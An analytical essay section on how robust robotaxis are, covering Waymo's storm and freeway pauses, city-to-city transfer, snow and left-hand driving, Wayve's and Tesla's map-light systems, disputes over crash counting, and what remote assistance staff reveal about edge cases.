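Withdrawing the service is the simplest way to avoid a difficult situation. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several of its cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Five days later, it suspended service across the Bay Area before another storm arrived. It had already stopped driving on freeways nationwide, according to Anderson (2026) in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*.

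A fleet that stops for everyone in a storm isn't as robust as the nurses, repair crews and people escaping flooding houses who still have to drive, and who mostly get where they are going. Stopping is still prudent, and sensible people stay home in storms too. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) says that the mayor had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel the week of the pause. Withdrawing a fleet from every freeway because of mistakes around closed lanes has no human equivalent, since a driver who made such a mistake would just be more careful next time.

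Not driving in storms also makes the crash comparison slightly unfair, because the human benchmark includes stormy days. Suppose Waymo's cars don't drive on the worst 2 percent of days, and people crash three times as often per mile on those days. Excluding those days would lower the human crash rate by only about 4 percent, so the difference explains very little of Waymo's advantage. Missing those days matters much more for robustness, because that is when a car would meet the most unusual conditions.

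### New cities, snow and driving on the left

Waymo's launch dates suggest that learned driving skills transfer between cities, so the company doesn't have to start almost from scratch in each one. Waymo began testing around Phoenix in 2016 and didn't open a fully driverless service to the public there until October 2020. It announced Tampa in November 2025 and opened there on September 1, 2026, the same day as San Diego and Denver. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas after those launches.

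The time Waymo needed to prepare a city fell from more than four years to about nine months, and it could prepare several at the same time. This is good evidence that most of the system carries over to new cities, though the nine months also included work such as mapping, getting permits and building depots. A better measure would be how often safety drivers had to correct the cars in the first weeks in a new city, compared with a city Waymo already knew.

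Snow is a harder test. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says Waymo's cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places like upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The software learns to distinguish snow, slush, ice and bare road, and slows down when it detects poor grip. On test tracks, engineers make the cars lose traction on ice. Waymo has also simulated driving in a snow-covered New Orleans, where snow is extremely rare.

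Tens of thousands of miles is only a few hours of driving for the whole fleet. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes over 50,000 miles, so even a record with no injury crashes would provide almost no evidence about safety in snow. Denver's first winter with paying passengers has just begun, and Waymo says it will set rules about when its cars may operate in local conditions. If Waymo stops the service in heavy snow, Denver will provide little evidence about how safely the cars drive in it.

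Driving on the left changes almost every turn and merge. In April 2025, drivers from a Tokyo taxi company began driving Waymo's cars by hand to collect data for maps and training. Waymo announced its plans for London in October 2025. Nearly a year later, Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) described a service from Uber and Wayve as the city's first, so Waymo had not yet opened there. Rowe and colleagues' network, trained on Japanese data, did well on American scenes in an open-loop test, so much of what a model learns on one side of the road may apply on the other.

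### Systems that rely less on maps

Wayve and Tesla don't use the kind of detailed map that Waymo does, so their cars should be able to drive on a new road before anyone has mapped it that way. In 2025, Wayve reported that its British-trained system needed about 500 hours of American driving, over eight weeks, to perform about as well in the US as in Britain. That is impressive transfer if the comparison is fair, but Wayve made the measurement itself, and safety drivers were supervising the cars.

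Wayve's London launch is less informative. London is difficult to drive in, and The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a medieval maze full of buses, cyclists and jaywalkers, but Wayve is a London company that has tested there for years. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) also reports that the cars had people behind the wheel when they opened to Uber passengers.

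Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is probably used on more unfamiliar roads than any other system, because private owners can turn it on almost anywhere in the United States. But owners have to supervise it constantly, so its crash rate is for the software and an attentive owner together, and doesn't show how safe the software would be alone.

The way Tesla counts crashes is also in dispute, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has asked regulators about it. In its safety statistics, Tesla attributes a crash to the software only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the software made a mistake and the owner took control ten seconds before a collision, the crash would be missing from Tesla's figures.

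Tesla's robotaxis in Austin don't depend on detailed maps or a passenger to supervise them, but they still rely on remote staff and a limited service area. A fair test would run Tesla's, Wayve's and Waymo's systems on the same unfamiliar roads, with Waymo's maps removed in half of its runs, and count the safety drivers' corrections.

### Does backup show that the tail is unsolved?

Marcus saw the cars' need for a human "nanny" as a sign that nobody had solved edge cases. Koopman writes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they aren't full teleoperators. The companies reply that their staff advise the cars but don't drive them. Waymo adds that it has materially reduced requests for help per mile and expects them to keep falling.

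The existence of backup staff doesn't prove Marcus right. A company would keep some on duty even if its cars needed them only once in a million miles, just as it keeps tow trucks. Human drivers also get help from passengers, police officers and strangers, but they mostly ask for directions. They seldom need help telling which lane the cones have closed or whether the bus ahead has its lights on, and Waymo's cars have sent requests for help with both kinds of scene.

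The companies' reply also has a gap. Suppose a fleet makes 101 requests for help per thousand miles, 100 about everyday uncertainties and one about an odd scene. If engineers eliminate the 100, the rate falls by 99 percent, but the cars still need help in every odd scene.

Motional's figures show a similar problem. About 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6 percent by early 2026. If the rate of other interactions stayed the same, the total rate fell by about 89 percent, which would be excellent progress on one known weakness. But Motional published only the shares, so the other interactions may have become more or less common.

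Three kinds of data would do much to settle the argument. The first is the number of answered requests per thousand miles, broken down by kind of scene to separate cabin checks from strange situations. The second is the share of answers that changed what the car was going to do, which Markey asked for and no company supplied. The third is what the car would have done without an answer, which engineers could estimate by replaying each scene in simulation without the agent's reply.

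Remote staff are mainly a convenience if the cars would have driven sensibly without help in nearly all the rare scenes. But if the cars would usually have blocked the road or done something dangerous, people are supplying much of the robustness, however low the crash rate is. Waymo logs every interaction and tracks requests by city and time of day, so it probably has most of the data needed to tell which is true.
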